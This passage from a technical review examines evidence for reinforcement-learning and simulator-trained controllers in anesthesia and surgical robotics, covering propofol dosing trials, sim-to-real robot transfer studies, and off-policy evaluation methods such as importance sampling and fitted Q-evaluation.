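The propofol study is the closest of these to surgical practice. It took place in an operating room at Stanford, though without any surgery. The 11 men and 4 women fasted for at least six hours beforehand, and the team monitored their vital signs to the usual standards for anesthesia. For each volunteer, an anesthesiologist switched on the agent with a BIS target of 40 or 60, chosen at random. Once the volunteer had settled at the target, the agent held it for 15 minutes. The team then applied the painful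 electrical stimulus and let the agent continue for another 15 minutes before switching to the other target and repeating the sequence.

The protections were fairly simple. The agent could infuse at most 6 ml (60 mg) of propofol a minute. Its policy was frozen, so it could not learn during a session. Moore and colleagues preferred this partly because an ethics board would find it easier to approve. The agent monitored only the BIS, so the clinicians watched the volunteer's breathing and blood pressure.

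The table compares the volunteers' results with the same agent's scores in simulation. The volunteers have two columns because the article's summary doesn't match the results it lists for each person. The last column gives the median of those 15 results.

| Measure | Team's limit | Simulation (median) | Volunteers, published summary | Volunteers, median of individual results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
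| Median performance error | ±5% | −0.17% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Median absolute performance error | 7.5% | 3.33% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Wobble | 5% | 3.30% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Root-mean-square error | 5 BIS points | 2.79 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Time within 5 points of the target | At least 80% | 82.4% | 85.5% | 76.1% |

The summary reports means in every row but the last, but the mean of the individual absolute errors is 6.5%, still well above the published 5.1%, so the use of means doesn't explain the mismatch. The article doesn't explain it either. The mismatch matters because the agent met all these limits according to the summary but missed two according to the individual results. Only 4 of the 15 volunteers spent at least 80% of the time within five points of the target.

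The typical error was larger in people than in simulation, by about 50% in the summary figures and by nearly 100% in the individual results. Neither figure is alarming in itself, since an error of 6.4% at a target of 50 is only about three BIS points. The agent showed almost no overall bias toward doses that were too high or too low, and its error hardly grew during the session.

The spread of results is more worrying. In simulation, the middle half of the 1,000 patients spent between 80.6% and 84.0% of the time close to the target. Only one of the 15 volunteers fell inside that range, and the others ranged from 59.9% to 87.0%. Some extra spread is expected because the volunteers' sessions lasted about an hour, against four for the simulated patients. But the simulated patients were supposed to be more varied than the volunteers, who were all slim and aged 18 to 26. The simulated patients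 evidently differed from each other much less than real people do.

The agent also did much worse at the deeper target. The median volunteer spent 89.1% of the time within five points of the BIS target when it was 60, but only 67.2% when it was 40. Moore and colleagues attributed this to the flat end of the curve relating propofol to the BIS, and to the drug that a heavily dosed body keeps releasing after the pump stops. They proposed adding the BIS to the agent's inputs so that it could tell a deep target from a light one.

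Two of the sessions went wrong for reasons unrelated to pharmacology. One volunteer coughed hard at the deeper target and later admitted to having a cold. That person's BIS was typically about seven points too high and stayed within five points of the target only 27.7% of the time. In another session, somebody set up the pump incorrectly after loading a fresh syringe, which cut the deeper phase to 17 minutes. Events like these are common in operating rooms.

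The volunteer sessions also supported, in a way simulation could not, the view that feedback can make up for an inaccurate patient model, at least in young, healthy people. During each session, a computer used the standard drug equations to predict the volunteer's BIS from the doses given. At the deeper target, these predictions were well off in most volunteers, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the error could change within a session. The agent still kept most volunteers reasonably near the target. One volunteer needed more propofol than the model predicted and another needed less, and the agent adjusted for both.

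### The oscillation in the pilot

Noise and delay together caused the oscillation in the pilot volunteers. The BIS fluctuates, so the monitor averages it over at least 15 seconds, and the team's software smoothed it further. This smoothing steadied the signal but delayed it, and the drug itself took time to act. If the reading is ten points above target, the agent gives more drug, and keeps giving it because the reading barely changes. By the time the smoothed reading falls, several doses have yet to reach the brain, and the BIS drops past the target. The agent stops the pump and has to wait, then reacts late again when the reading rises.

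The team replaced the heavy smoothing with fuzzy classification, so that a brief jump in the BIS changes the agent's inputs only slightly, without the delay that a strong filter adds. This worked well enough for the study to go ahead, but Moore and colleagues had not systematically compared it with other filters, and the BIS still oscillated more than the team wanted in some of the 15 volunteers. In the worst case, at the deeper target, the typical swing was about six BIS points.

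The problem showed up in people even though noise and delay are both easy to put into equations. The agent in the main study was therefore partly a product of that earlier human testing, so its results can't show that simulated practice alone would have been enough.

### What volunteers without surgery cannot show

The volunteers resembled the young, healthy people whose responses the simulator was based on. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the people who could benefit most from individualized dosing, such as the critically ill and the severely obese, are among those the models describe worst.

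Surgery adds problems that the study left out. Painful stimulation can last for hours, the patient may lose blood or have unstable blood pressure, and electrical cutting tools can disturb the brain-wave signal. The agent wasn't equipped to cope reliably with a long loss of the BIS signal, and the team said it would need to be part of a larger, more robust system. It was also slow, taking about 12.5 minutes to put a volunteer under, and the main scores leave out this induction period.

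The absence of surgery sometimes made the agent's task harder. The volunteers received propofol, which does not relieve pain, without the opioid painkiller that patients usually get with it. Eight volunteers showed a clear arousal when the team applied the stimulus at the lighter target, and five did at the deeper one. The agent brought the BIS back under control each time, but it might have had less to correct if the volunteers had received an opioid.

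The oddest difficulty came when the target BIS rose from 40 to 60. The agent correctly stopped the pump and waited for the anesthesia to lighten, but in five of the eight volunteers who underwent this change, the BIS barely moved. In one case it stayed near 40 for ten minutes with no propofol going in, while the drug equations predicted a reading close to full wakefulness. When the clinicians told the volunteer to wake up and briefly shook their shoulder, the BIS rose sharply. The volunteer had apparently drifted from anesthesia into ordinary sleep.

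A noisy operating room and a surgeon at work would normally prevent this, so it is partly an artifact of testing people in a quiet room. But it also shows a weakness in the signal, because the same BIS reading can come from someone heavily dosed with propofol or from someone who would wake at a touch on the shoulder. The agent could not distinguish the two, and training on a simulated patient who never falls asleep could not have taught it to. The clinicians worked it out because they knew how long the pump had been off.

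### Conventional closed loops in surgical patients

Conventional controllers have much stronger evidence. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, ran a randomized trial of the CONCERT-CL system in 180 surgical patients at three Chinese hospitals. The patients were 18 to 65 years old and fairly healthy, and their operations were expected to last more than two hours. Every patient received propofol from a target-controlled infusion pump. The system adjusted the target drug concentration automatically for half the patients, and an experienced anesthesiologist adjusted it by hand for the others while watching the BIS.

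CONCERT-CL does not use RL. It reads the BIS every five seconds, averages the readings over three minutes, and looks up the propofol concentration assigned to that BIS level. If the BIS stays outside 45 to 55 for a while, the system shifts the concentrations assigned to each level.

| Result during maintenance | Automatic | By hand | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with BIS between 40 and 60 | 84.1% | 79.9% | Yes |
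| Median absolute performance error | 10.1% | 11.7% | Yes |
| Wobble | 8.0% | 8.2% | No |
| Propofol adjustments per hour | 31.6 | 6.8 | Yes |
| Propofol dose (mg per kg per hour) | 5.28 | 5.52 | No |
| Time from stopping the drugs to removing the breathing tube | 8.9 minutes | 9.2 minutes | No |

The automatic system controlled the BIS slightly better. Over a maintenance period of 200 minutes, the difference in the first row is about eight extra minutes in the recommended range. The trial's main outcome, a score combining accuracy, wobble and time in range, also favored the system. However, the team registered the trial only after recruitment ended, so readers can't check the choice of main outcome against a public record made in advance.

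Any benefit to the patients is harder to find. Moore and colleagues cited earlier studies linking computer-controlled dosing with lower drug use and quicker recovery, but CONCERT-CL clearly achieved neither. The trial was also too small to show that the system prevents awareness during surgery, because at the 0.13% rate Moore's team quotes, 180 patients would most likely include no cases. The system did spare the anesthesiologists many small adjustments. Liu and colleagues argue that this frees them to pay more attention to the rest of the patient, which is plausible, but they did not measure whether it happened.

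Later work has automated more of the anesthetic. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) compared a system that controls all three drugs, including the muscle relaxant rocuronium, with management by anesthesiologists in Japan.

### Do these trials support learned controllers too?

A developer might argue that if automatic control works in surgical patients, it shouldn't matter how the controller got its rule. The propofol agent reads the same kind of monitor, gives the same drug and aims for the same range of BIS values as other automatic controllers.

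This is partly right, because CONCERT-CL shows that the BIS can serve as a control signal during real operations, that a pump can respond to it for hours, and that anesthesiologists can supervise the system. An RL developer doesn't have to prove those things from scratch. The trials also suggest that the problems in the pilot were not unique to RL. Moore and colleagues point to earlier PID controllers that also oscillated around the BIS target, one of them during surgery, and any controller has to deal with a slow-acting drug and a noisy signal.

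Those trials provide no evidence for the learned policy itself. CONCERT-CL's rule is short enough that an anesthesiologist can read it and predict what it will do. The propofol agent's policy is a table of a million entries, and nothing guarantees that similar states have similar doses. Whether a particular entry is sensible depends on how often the agent visited that state in training and how the simulator responded there.

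The two controllers also work within different systems. CONCERT-CL sets a target drug concentration, and the pump's own model calculates the infusion rate, while the propofol agent sets the rate directly. CONCERT-CL can hold its current target when the BIS signal is disturbed, and its users could switch to manual control at any time. A developer who replaced CONCERT-CL's rule with a learned policy would keep some of these protections, which would make the existing trials more relevant. But the new policy could still set an unsuitable concentration, and only testing that policy would show how often this happened.

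One defense of the learned agent is that its policy was frozen, so it could not change its behavior halfway through an operation. On a given day it was as fixed as any PID controller, and testers could in principle examine every entry in its table. But to check a dose, they would need to know what it would do to a patient in that state, and for unusual states the only available prediction may come from the same simulator that trained the agent.

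The conventional trials also make RL harder to justify, because a learned controller that beats manual dosing may still be no better than a simple rule that hospitals can already inspect. A fair test would randomly assign surgical patients to the learned controller or a well-tuned conventional one, and compare recovery and complications as well as the BIS. The propofol agent's typical error of 6.4% can't be fairly compared with CONCERT-CL's 10.1%, because the agent was tested on volunteers who weren't having surgery.

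In 2014, Moore and colleagues wrote that they could draw no strong conclusions about RL in anesthesia until someone had repeated their results during actual surgery. A limited search of PubMed alone found no trial in which an RL agent dosed patients during an operation. All three RL entries in Zarei and Torgerson's 2025 table of studies are simulations. The table's only entry with a clinical setting is a neural network that predicts the BIS.

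## How well do surgical skills learned in simulation carry over to real robots?

Developers can load a simulator-trained policy onto a real surgical robot and count how often it succeeds, without a patient. Counts from different teams are hard to compare because surgical robotics has no universally adopted set of benchmark tasks, as Shahid and colleagues point out. The most useful evidence comes from an October 2026 study that ran eight versions of one policy in simulation and on a real robot, and from a Hong Kong project that tested a reinforcement-learned policy on a live pig.

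### What a surgical simulator has to reproduce

Moore's simulated patient only had to return one number, the BIS, but a surgical simulator has to render the scene and compute what happens when a moving instrument touches something soft.

Visual realism matters because a policy that works from raw camera images can come to depend on anything in them, including the color of the drapes. Simulated images differ from real ones in lighting, texture and clutter. Shahid and colleagues also note that simulation platforms don't yet fully capture bleeding and surgical smoke.

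Soft tissue stretches, folds and slips, and it behaves differently as a cut gets longer. Many simulators approximate this behavior with the finite-element method, which divides the tissue into small pieces and calculates how each one pulls on its neighbors. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* describes an early case in which Thananjeyan and colleagues trained an RL agent to stretch and cut simulated tissue in two dimensions. The agent cut accurately, but on the real robot the mismatch between simulated and real material sometimes led to entanglement and unwanted deformation. Most RL policies for surgery also rely on vision alone, according to Shahid and colleagues, so they can't sense when they are pulling too hard.

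The arm also introduces errors. Robots of the da Vinci type move their instruments with cables that flex, and their joints have play, so a joint's final position depends partly on where it started. As a result, the sensors give slightly wrong joint angles, and the arm ends up near the point it was commanded to reach. A simulated arm goes exactly where the policy sends it unless the developers build in these faults.

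### Moving a policy to hardware without retraining

*Zero-shot transfer* means running a policy on a real robot without training it further there. Engineers still have to match the camera to the simulation, set up the arm and write software that turns real images into the inputs the policy takes. The outcome can depend on that work as much as on the training.

One method is domain randomization, which Schamberg's team used for its simulated patients. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning*, applied it to the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of the commercial robot. In each practice episode, they gave every simulated joint a random error of up to 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. At a joint 20 cm from the instrument's tip, the largest error would move the tip by a centimeter. They also moved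 the simulated camera by up to 2 cm and turned it by up to 10 degrees.

The team first used RL to train a "teacher" policy to follow a path using the true joint angles, which only a simulator can supply. They then trained a "student" policy to imitate the teacher using the faulty angles and five points on the instrument that a camera can track. In simulation, the teacher strayed about 0.6 mm from the path and the student about 1.2 mm. The team then ran the student on the real robot, where an operator has to mark the five points by hand in the first image.

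The simulated errors were independent of each other and stayed fixed during an episode, whereas real errors are related across joints and change with the arm's position and recent movements. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this but rely on a wide enough range of simple errors to cover the complicated real ones. This assumption is common in robotics, and only tests on the real robot can show whether it holds.

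Developers can also address the visual gap between simulated and real images. *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation* (2024) describes a policy for tissue retraction, which means pulling tissue aside so that the surgeon can see. The developers trained the policy on simulated images and closed the gap with pixel-level domain adaptation, which translates between the look of simulated and real images. This method doesn't need matched pairs of simulated and real images, which would be laborious to collect.

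A more drastic option is to remove most of the image, so that the policy never sees the parts that differ.

### One skill measured in both settings

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took this last approach in *SimRetract*, using a robot arm to assist in open surgery. The surgeon places a retractor, a metal hand tool that holds a wound open, and an assistant often takes it over and keeps it still. To take the assistant's place, the robot had to grasp the exposed part of the retractor's shaft, next to the surgeon's hand, without shifting the tissue.

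SimRetract's policy learned by imitation rather than RL, using demonstrations generated by a scripted program in the simulator. The program used the simulated retractor's exact position to plan a grasp, and kept the attempt only if the retractor barely moved. The team collected 500 of these demonstrations and another 1,000 in which the program knocked the arm off course and then recovered. They used both sets to adapt π₀, an existing model that turns images and a written instruction into robot movements. The study is still good evidence about simulators, because all of the policy's training on this task was simulated and the team measured the same skill in both settings.

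On the real robot, separate software finds the retractor in the camera image, and a mask blanks out everything else. The policy receives the masked color image, the distance to each visible point, the arm's joint positions and the orientation of the flat shaft.

For the real-robot test, two attending surgeons each set up 25 retractor positions on an abdominal phantom, an artificial torso with tissue-like material. The team photographed each position from two sides, and a surgeon re-created it for every version of the policy. Each version had one attempt per position. A trial counted as *grasped* if the retractor stayed in the gripper after the surgeon let go, and as *held* only if the tissue also stayed where the surgeon had put it, preserving the view into the wound. The team also tested every version on the same 50 simulated positions, which were not copies of the real ones.

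Besides the full policy, the team trained seven versions that each lacked one feature:

| Version | Grasped in simulation | Average shift of the retractor's tip in simulation | Grasped on the robot | Difference in grasp rate (points) | Held on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 94% | 8.0 mm | 90% | −4 | 78% |
| No practice with blanked-out inputs | 96% | 9.9 mm | 88% | −8 | 68% |
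| No recovery demonstrations | 80% | 15.6 mm | 78% | −2 | 34% |
| Half the demonstrations | 82% | 13.1 mm | 58% | −24 | 18% |
| No information on shaft orientation | 84% | 20.0 mm | 76% | −8 | 58% |
| No instrument mask | 88% | 9.3 mm | 22% | −66 | 12% |
| No smoothing of the approach | 86% | 8.8 mm | 54% | −32 | 42% |
| No straight final approach | 84% | 10.2 mm | 68% | −16 | 36% |

Grasp rates ranged from 80% to 96% in simulation and from 22% to 90% on the real robot. Removing the mask lowered the rate by six percentage points in simulation and by 68 on the robot.

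The simulator's design makes the reason fairly clear. The simulated scene contained a hand and something to hide the retractor's hook, but no phantom, surgeon or operating room. The team therefore trained and tested the policy without a mask against the same kind of sparse background in simulation, whereas the real scene also included drapes, a torso and a person. In 29 of this policy's 39 failures on the robot, the arm bumped into something before it began to grasp, usually the retractor and twice the surgeon's hand.

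The way the arm moved also mattered more on the real robot than in simulation. Smoothing the movement added 8 points in simulation and 36 on the robot, while a straight final approach added 10 points in simulation and 22 on the robot. Without smoothing, the real gripper often overshot to the side of the shaft. The real arm doesn't follow commands perfectly, and a gentler path leaves room to correct the error.

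Leaving out the recovery demonstrations revealed a different problem. The real grasp rate fell only from 90% to 78%, about what the simulator suggested, but the held rate fell from 78% to 34%. The robot still usually grasped the retractor, but then often spoiled the surgeon's exposure. The simulator couldn't score exposure because it had no soft tissue, and its nearest substitute was how far the retractor's tip moved. Across the eight versions, tip movement had almost no correlation with the real held rate (−0.05). The version with the largest simulated shift, 20.0 mm, held the exposure in 58% of real trials, while the maskless version shifted the tip by only 9.3 mm in simulation and held the exposure in 12% of real trials.

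### Did the simulated scores predict the real ones?

The eight pairs of grasp rates allow a rough calculation. Pearson's correlation coefficient is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. With *x* for the simulated rates, *y* for the real ones and a bar for the average,

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²] = 255.5 / √(223.5 × 3,447.5) ≈ 0.29

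With a correlation of 0.29, linear prediction from the simulated scores explains only about 8% of the variation in the real ones.

The correlation of 0.29 is not a reliable estimate of how well surgical simulation predicts performance on real robots. The eight versions are not a random sample of surgical policies, since the team deliberately damaged seven of them to find out what mattered. Removing the maskless version alone raises the correlation to 0.63. The simulated scores are also close together. With 50 trials, a rate of 88% has a standard error of nearly five points, so much of the spread between 80% and 96% could be chance, and chance differences can't predict performance on the real robot.

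The maskless version matters more than the coefficient. It ranked third of eight in simulation but was the worst by a wide margin on the robot, and a developer could not have predicted this from its simulated grasp rate.

The SimRetract team also got a more favorable result when it trained two other kinds of network, SmolVLA and ACT, with the same masks and approach to movement. SmolVLA grasped 80% of retractors in simulation and 74% on the robot, ACT grasped 52% and 48%, and the full policy grasped 94% and 90%. The simulation results ranked the three networks correctly and were within six percentage points of the robot results. Three networks is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because a simulator can compare policies fairly when they all ignore the things it gets wrong. It does not reliably show which things a policy needs to ignore, and the team learned how much the mask helped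 by running the robot.

The real robot was tested only on a phantom, and each trial ended at the handoff, so the study can't show whether the robot would hold a retractor steady through an operation. The robot's operator also recorded the outcomes and may have known which version was running, which could have influenced judgments about whether the exposure was preserved. The policy has no separate system to watch for collisions, and Wang and colleagues say future work should add one, along with safe stopping and a way to return control to the surgeon.

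The failures also clustered at certain positions. The team tested the full policy on two retractors not used in training. It held the exposure in 64% of trials with an Army–Navy retractor, which has a similar flat shaft, and in 50% with a Richardson, which has a round handle. If failures with the three instruments were unrelated, the robot should have failed with all three at about two of the 50 positions, but it did so at six. Some positions are hard for this policy, and a surgeon who preferred one of them would see much worse performance than the average.

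### A reinforcement-learned policy in a live pig

The Hong Kong system, which Long and colleagues described in *Science Robotics* in 2025, is the best-known case of a policy trained by RL in a simulator and then used in a living body. Their group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) trained the control policy in SurRoL, a surgical simulator it had developed with Johns Hopkins University and released to other researchers in 2021. According to CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025), the robot received no further training in the physical world.

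In CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation*, the RL policy is one of four parts, alongside visual parsing, a perceptual regressor and a visual servoing controller. Large pretrained vision models interpret the endoscope image and estimate depth. The regressor converts their output into physically meaningful quantities that a simulator can also supply. The policy uses these quantities to choose a movement, and a conventional controller uses the camera to guide the instrument precisely.

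This arrangement addresses the problem that made SimRetract's maskless version fail. The vision models handle the appearance of real tissue, so the policy can work with much the same inputs as in the simulator. But the pig experiment therefore tested the whole system rather than the policy alone. The conventional controller may have contributed as much as the policy to any accurate clipping. Even a flawless policy would clip the wrong thing if the vision models mistook a fold of fat for a vessel.

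The researchers first tested the system ex vivo, on a pig's stomach with two of its arteries preserved. They then used the Sentire surgical robot, made by Cornerstone Robotics, to operate on a live pig of about 30 kg. The system retracted tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel, with the robot's stereo endoscope as its only sensor. Yip Hon-chi, the surgeon who led the animal tests, said in CUHK's announcement that performance remained stable when lighting and the appearance of the tissue changed.

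The announcement reports that the system performed these tasks successfully, but doesn't give the number of attempts, failures or interventions. The results show that a policy trained in a simulator can work in a living animal, but not how often it does. Without that rate and a simulated success rate for the same tasks, nobody can calculate the sim-to-real gap. The consequences of failure also differ between tasks, since a robot can pick up a dropped piece of gauze, but putting a clip on the wrong vessel can injure the patient.

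People remained in charge throughout the live test. MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics Completes World's First Clinical Validation of Autonomous Surgery* says it used a "supervised autonomy" safety mode, and CUHK describes the robot as a surgeon's "third hand" for routine tasks. The test is therefore evidence only for supervised action on three short tasks.

That headline's phrase "clinical validation" is wrong, because no patient took part and CUHK itself calls the setting pre-clinical. MedTech Spectrum also notes that a co-founder of Cornerstone was the study's corresponding author. This is normal for engineering research, but it is a reason to want an independent group to repeat the study.

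Other robots have since operated on live pigs, but a surgeon remotely controlled the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*. Those operations therefore provide no evidence about learned autonomy.

### Steering a wire through an artery

To open a blocked coronary artery, doctors first thread a thin guidewire through the blood vessels to the blockage. They can only push, pull and twist the wire from outside the body. The task suits RL fairly well because it has few possible actions and a clear destination.

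In *Sim4EndoR*, Yao, Ban and colleagues (2025) trained agents for this task in a three-dimensional simulator. The state is the position and velocity of the wire's tip, and an action moves the wire forward or back and rotates it. The agent earns a small reward for getting closer to the target and 100 points for coming within 1 mm of it. It loses 100 points if it fails, for example by colliding with the vessel wall.

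The results depended on how the team defined "closer". When it measured distance along the vessels, its main algorithm reached each of two targets in eight of ten simulated trials. With straight-line distance, the same algorithm reached one target in three trials and the other in one, and many of the training runs never settled on a policy. A straight line passes through vessel walls, so a wire can get nearer to its target while heading into the wrong branch.

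The team then trained an agent on a model of one vascular phantom and ran that agent on a robot with the phantom itself.

| Target | Successes in simulation | Successes on the physical phantom |
|---|---|---|
| A (easier) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| B (harder) | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The difference is a single run. A system with a true success rate of 60% at target B would succeed in at least four of five runs about a third of the time, so these figures are compatible with no gap or a large one. Yao and colleagues conclude that success rates exceeded 70% across tasks in both settings. That is true of the two targets combined, but the physical success rate for target B was 60%.

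The phantom was also a favourable test because the agent had practised in an accurate simulation of its vessels, made from a CT scan. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the silicone phantom's properties differ from those of human tissue and that their model of the wire's tip needs more work.

The result is also weaker evidence about closed-loop control because the team says that in its illustrated run, the wire reached the target without any real-time position feedback. The agent's state is the tip's position and velocity, so the robot may have been carrying out moves worked out in the simulator rather than responding to the real wire. That would be a decent test of the simulator's physics, but a robot working this way would continue with the same moves even if the wire snagged on a plaque.

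### Learning from real tissue instead

SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins robot, avoids much of the problem because it was trained without a simulator. Its training videos were captioned recordings of operations on pig cadavers, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, so they showed real tissue and instruments. But surgeons have to supply the demonstrations for this kind of training. SimRetract uses simulation partly because experts' time is scarce.

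*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two policies. A high-level policy selects the next step and outputs it as an instruction in ordinary language, which a low-level policy turns into movement. The high-level policy can also issue a correction when the movement goes wrong. Corrections matter in a long procedure because a small early slip can leave the robot in a position that no demonstration covered. SimRetract's recovery demonstrations serve the same purpose.

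None of the eight gallbladders in the test had been in the robot's training data, and nobody intervened. The robot performed only the clipping and cutting stage of the removal. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins' AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* adds that it kept working when blood-like dyes obscured the tissue and corrected itself when an instrument missed its position at first.

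SRT-H performed a longer and more delicate task than SimRetract or the Hong Kong system, and its successes were clearly counted. But eight successes can't rule out a substantial failure rate, and the organs were dead. Dye can hide a duct, but it doesn't reproduce a torn artery that keeps bleeding while the robot looks for the source. A living abdomen also moves with every breath, and a badly placed clip can let bile or blood leak after the robot has finished. SRT-H doesn't rely on a simulator that could misrepresent these conditions, but it has no experience of them either. The ex vivo trials could not measure how well its skills carry over from dead tissue to living tissue.

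Researchers have begun to use imitation learning to transfer surgical skills to real robots. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a two-handed policy for keyhole removal of the appendix that was trained without any demonstrations collected on a robot and then operated in vivo.

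## Can past patients' records take the place of a simulator?

SRT-H did not need a simulator because its developers had recordings of operations on real tissue. Hospitals' patient records contain far more decisions than those recordings, and some developers prefer these records to any simulator built from equations.

*Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning* argues that a PK/PD model built on population averages can be badly wrong about an individual. Records don't depend on such a model. They come from real patients, some of whom were old or overweight, took other medicines or bled, and the next blood-pressure reading reflects all of this, including effects nobody could have put into an equation. But a simulator can predict, perhaps wrongly, how a patient would have responded to a dose they never got, while an analyst with records has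 to estimate that from other patients.

### Two agents trained on operating-room records

The policy-constrained propofol agent learned from records of brain operations at West China Hospital. Its developers started with 6,303 operations and discarded those that were short, had large gaps in the data or used inhaled anesthetics. That left 1,293, with 284,281 one-minute records. Each minute, the agent receives 19 quantities, including age, weight, recent blood pressures and the dose of an opioid, and sets the propofol rate.

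The reward depends mainly on mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries. The agent earns one point when the pressure is within 15% of a target and half a point when it is 15% to 30% away, and loses a point beyond that. The BIS appears in neither the reward nor the agent's inputs, so the agent would earn the full point for a patient who was awake with a normal blood pressure. The target is the patient's own average pressure over the whole operation, which can't be known until the operation ends. A live version would need a different target, and the published scores don't show how the agent would perform with one.

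A smaller part of the reward penalizes propofol use. The team wanted the agent to limit the dose only when the pressure was near its target. But the published formula multiplies the dose by the relative pressure error, so the penalty is zero at the target and grows as the pressure moves away.

With no new trials to correct it, an agent can also overrate a dose that nobody gave. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, explains that the mistake then spreads, because each update passes the inflated value back to earlier states. The propofol team therefore used conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty during training:

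α[log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*ᵣ)]

The sum runs over all possible doses, *a*ᵣ is the dose in the record, and α sets the penalty's weight. Suppose there are only two doses, and the recorded one has a value of 5 and the untried one a value of 2. The bracket then comes to 0.05. If the values are swapped, it comes to 3.05, and training pushes the untried dose's value down. The policy constraint in the method's name is another term, which discourages doses an anesthesiologist would be unlikely to give.

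Without these restraints, a standard RL algorithm recommended doses that differed from the anesthesiologists' by 79% on average, compared with 7.9% for the final agent. The final agent also used 5% less propofol, and the team estimated that it would earn a total reward of 73.1, against 59.1 for the anesthesiologists. The team counts both the higher reward and the close agreement in the agent's favor, but a 24% higher reward needs a good explanation when the agent recommends nearly the same doses for the same patients.

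Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, worked on a different task, ventilating patients as they emerge from general anesthesia. A machine usually breathes for the patient during anesthesia, and as the drugs wear off, the anesthesiologist has to judge when to stop it and when to help by hand. Every second, their agent chooses whether to ventilate. Its inputs are the drug concentrations, airway pressure, oxygen, carbon dioxide, heart rate, blood pressure and signs that the patient has begun to breathe. The reward penalizes low oxygen, long pauses in breathing, and large rises in heart rate, blood pressure or airway pressure.

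The team used 14,306 operations at Seoul National University Hospital, keeping 2,146 of them for testing, and also tested on 406 from another hospital. On a reward scale from −1 to 1, the lower 95% bound for the best agent was 0.185, while the upper bound for clinicians was −0.406. At the other hospital, the agent's lower bound was 0.506 and the clinicians' upper bound was 0.154. The team had built 300 versions and kept the one with the highest lower bound. This favors versions whose estimates happen to be too high, so the other hospital is the fairer test, although it supplied far fewer cases.

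### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

No patient received either agent's recommendations, so both sets of scores depend on off-policy evaluation. One form of it, *importance sampling*, gives extra weight to patients whose clinicians happened to do what the agent would have done. For patient *i*, the weight is

*w*ᵢ = ∏ π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / μ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

Here π is the probability that the agent would choose the recorded action in that state, μ is the probability that clinicians would, and ∏ means multiplying the ratios for all of the patient's decisions. If *G*ᵢ is the patient's total reward, the estimate for *n* patients is

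*V* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ*G*ᵢ

An agent that always makes the same choice in a given state has a π of 1 for that choice and 0 for any other. A patient's weight therefore falls to zero if even one recorded choice differs from the agent's.

Suppose 10,000 patients each went through 20 decisions, and clinicians matched the agent's choice 70% of the time. The chance of matching all 20 is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so about eight patients received the agent's whole plan. Each of them gets a weight of about 1,250, and the other 9,992 get a weight of zero. Let *G* be 1 for a patient who survived and 0 for one who died. If 12 patients had matched instead of eight, and all had survived, the formula would give a survival rate of 150%.

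*Weighted importance sampling* prevents this by dividing by the total weight instead of by the number of patients:

*V* = Σ *w*ᵢ*G*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

With seven survivors among eight matching patients, the estimate is 87.5%. The result is now at least a possible survival rate, though it has some bias in small samples. It still depends on only eight of the study's 10,000 patients, and one more death among them would reduce it to 75%.

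The shortage is worse in anesthesia because an agent acts often. The propofol records average 220 one-minute decisions per operation. Even if anesthesiologists matched the agent 95% of the time, and each minute were independent, only about one operation in 80,000 would follow the agent's whole plan.

Both teams therefore used *fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), which doesn't need any patient to have followed the whole plan. It works as follows:

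1. The analyst freezes the policy and starts with a rough estimate of *Q*.
2. For each recorded step, the program takes the state *s*, the clinician's action *a*, the reward *r* and the next state *s′*, and works out which action the policy would choose in *s′*.
3. It calculates a target for that step, *y* = *r* + γ*Q*(*s′*, π(*s′*)), where π(*s′*) is the policy's choice.
4. It adjusts *Q* to fit the targets for all the recorded steps, recalculates the targets and repeats.
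5. It averages *Q*(*s*₀, π(*s*₀)) over the patients' starting states *s*₀, which gives the policy's estimated total reward.

If the reward for a recorded minute is one point, the policy's choice in the next state has an estimated value of 60, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4. The update resembles Q-learning but uses the frozen policy's choice instead of the highest-valued action.

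FQE in effect joins pieces of different patients' treatment into a course that none of them received. This makes much better use of the data, but the 60 in the example is an estimate, and it may be far off if no clinician ever gave that dose to a patient in a similar state.

Patient records can lack most of the treatments an agent could choose. For the ventilation agent in *IntelliLung* (2025), Yousuf, Li and colleagues divided six ventilator settings into ranges, which gave 26,880 possible combinations, but only 1,870 occurred in the data. They barred the agent from choosing any of the others because RL cannot estimate their effects from those records. Each chosen range still has to be converted into an exact setting, though, and the team found that this step can take the policy back outside the data.

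Analysts can check FQE's estimates directly only for treatment that patients received. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) tested FQE on the records of 12,209 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. The estimates agreed well with the recorded rewards for the clinicians' own decisions and for a policy that copied them. FQE also predicted higher rewards for the RL agents, but these agents chose different treatments from the clinicians, so the records contained no results to check those predictions against.

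### What the anesthesiologist saw and nobody recorded

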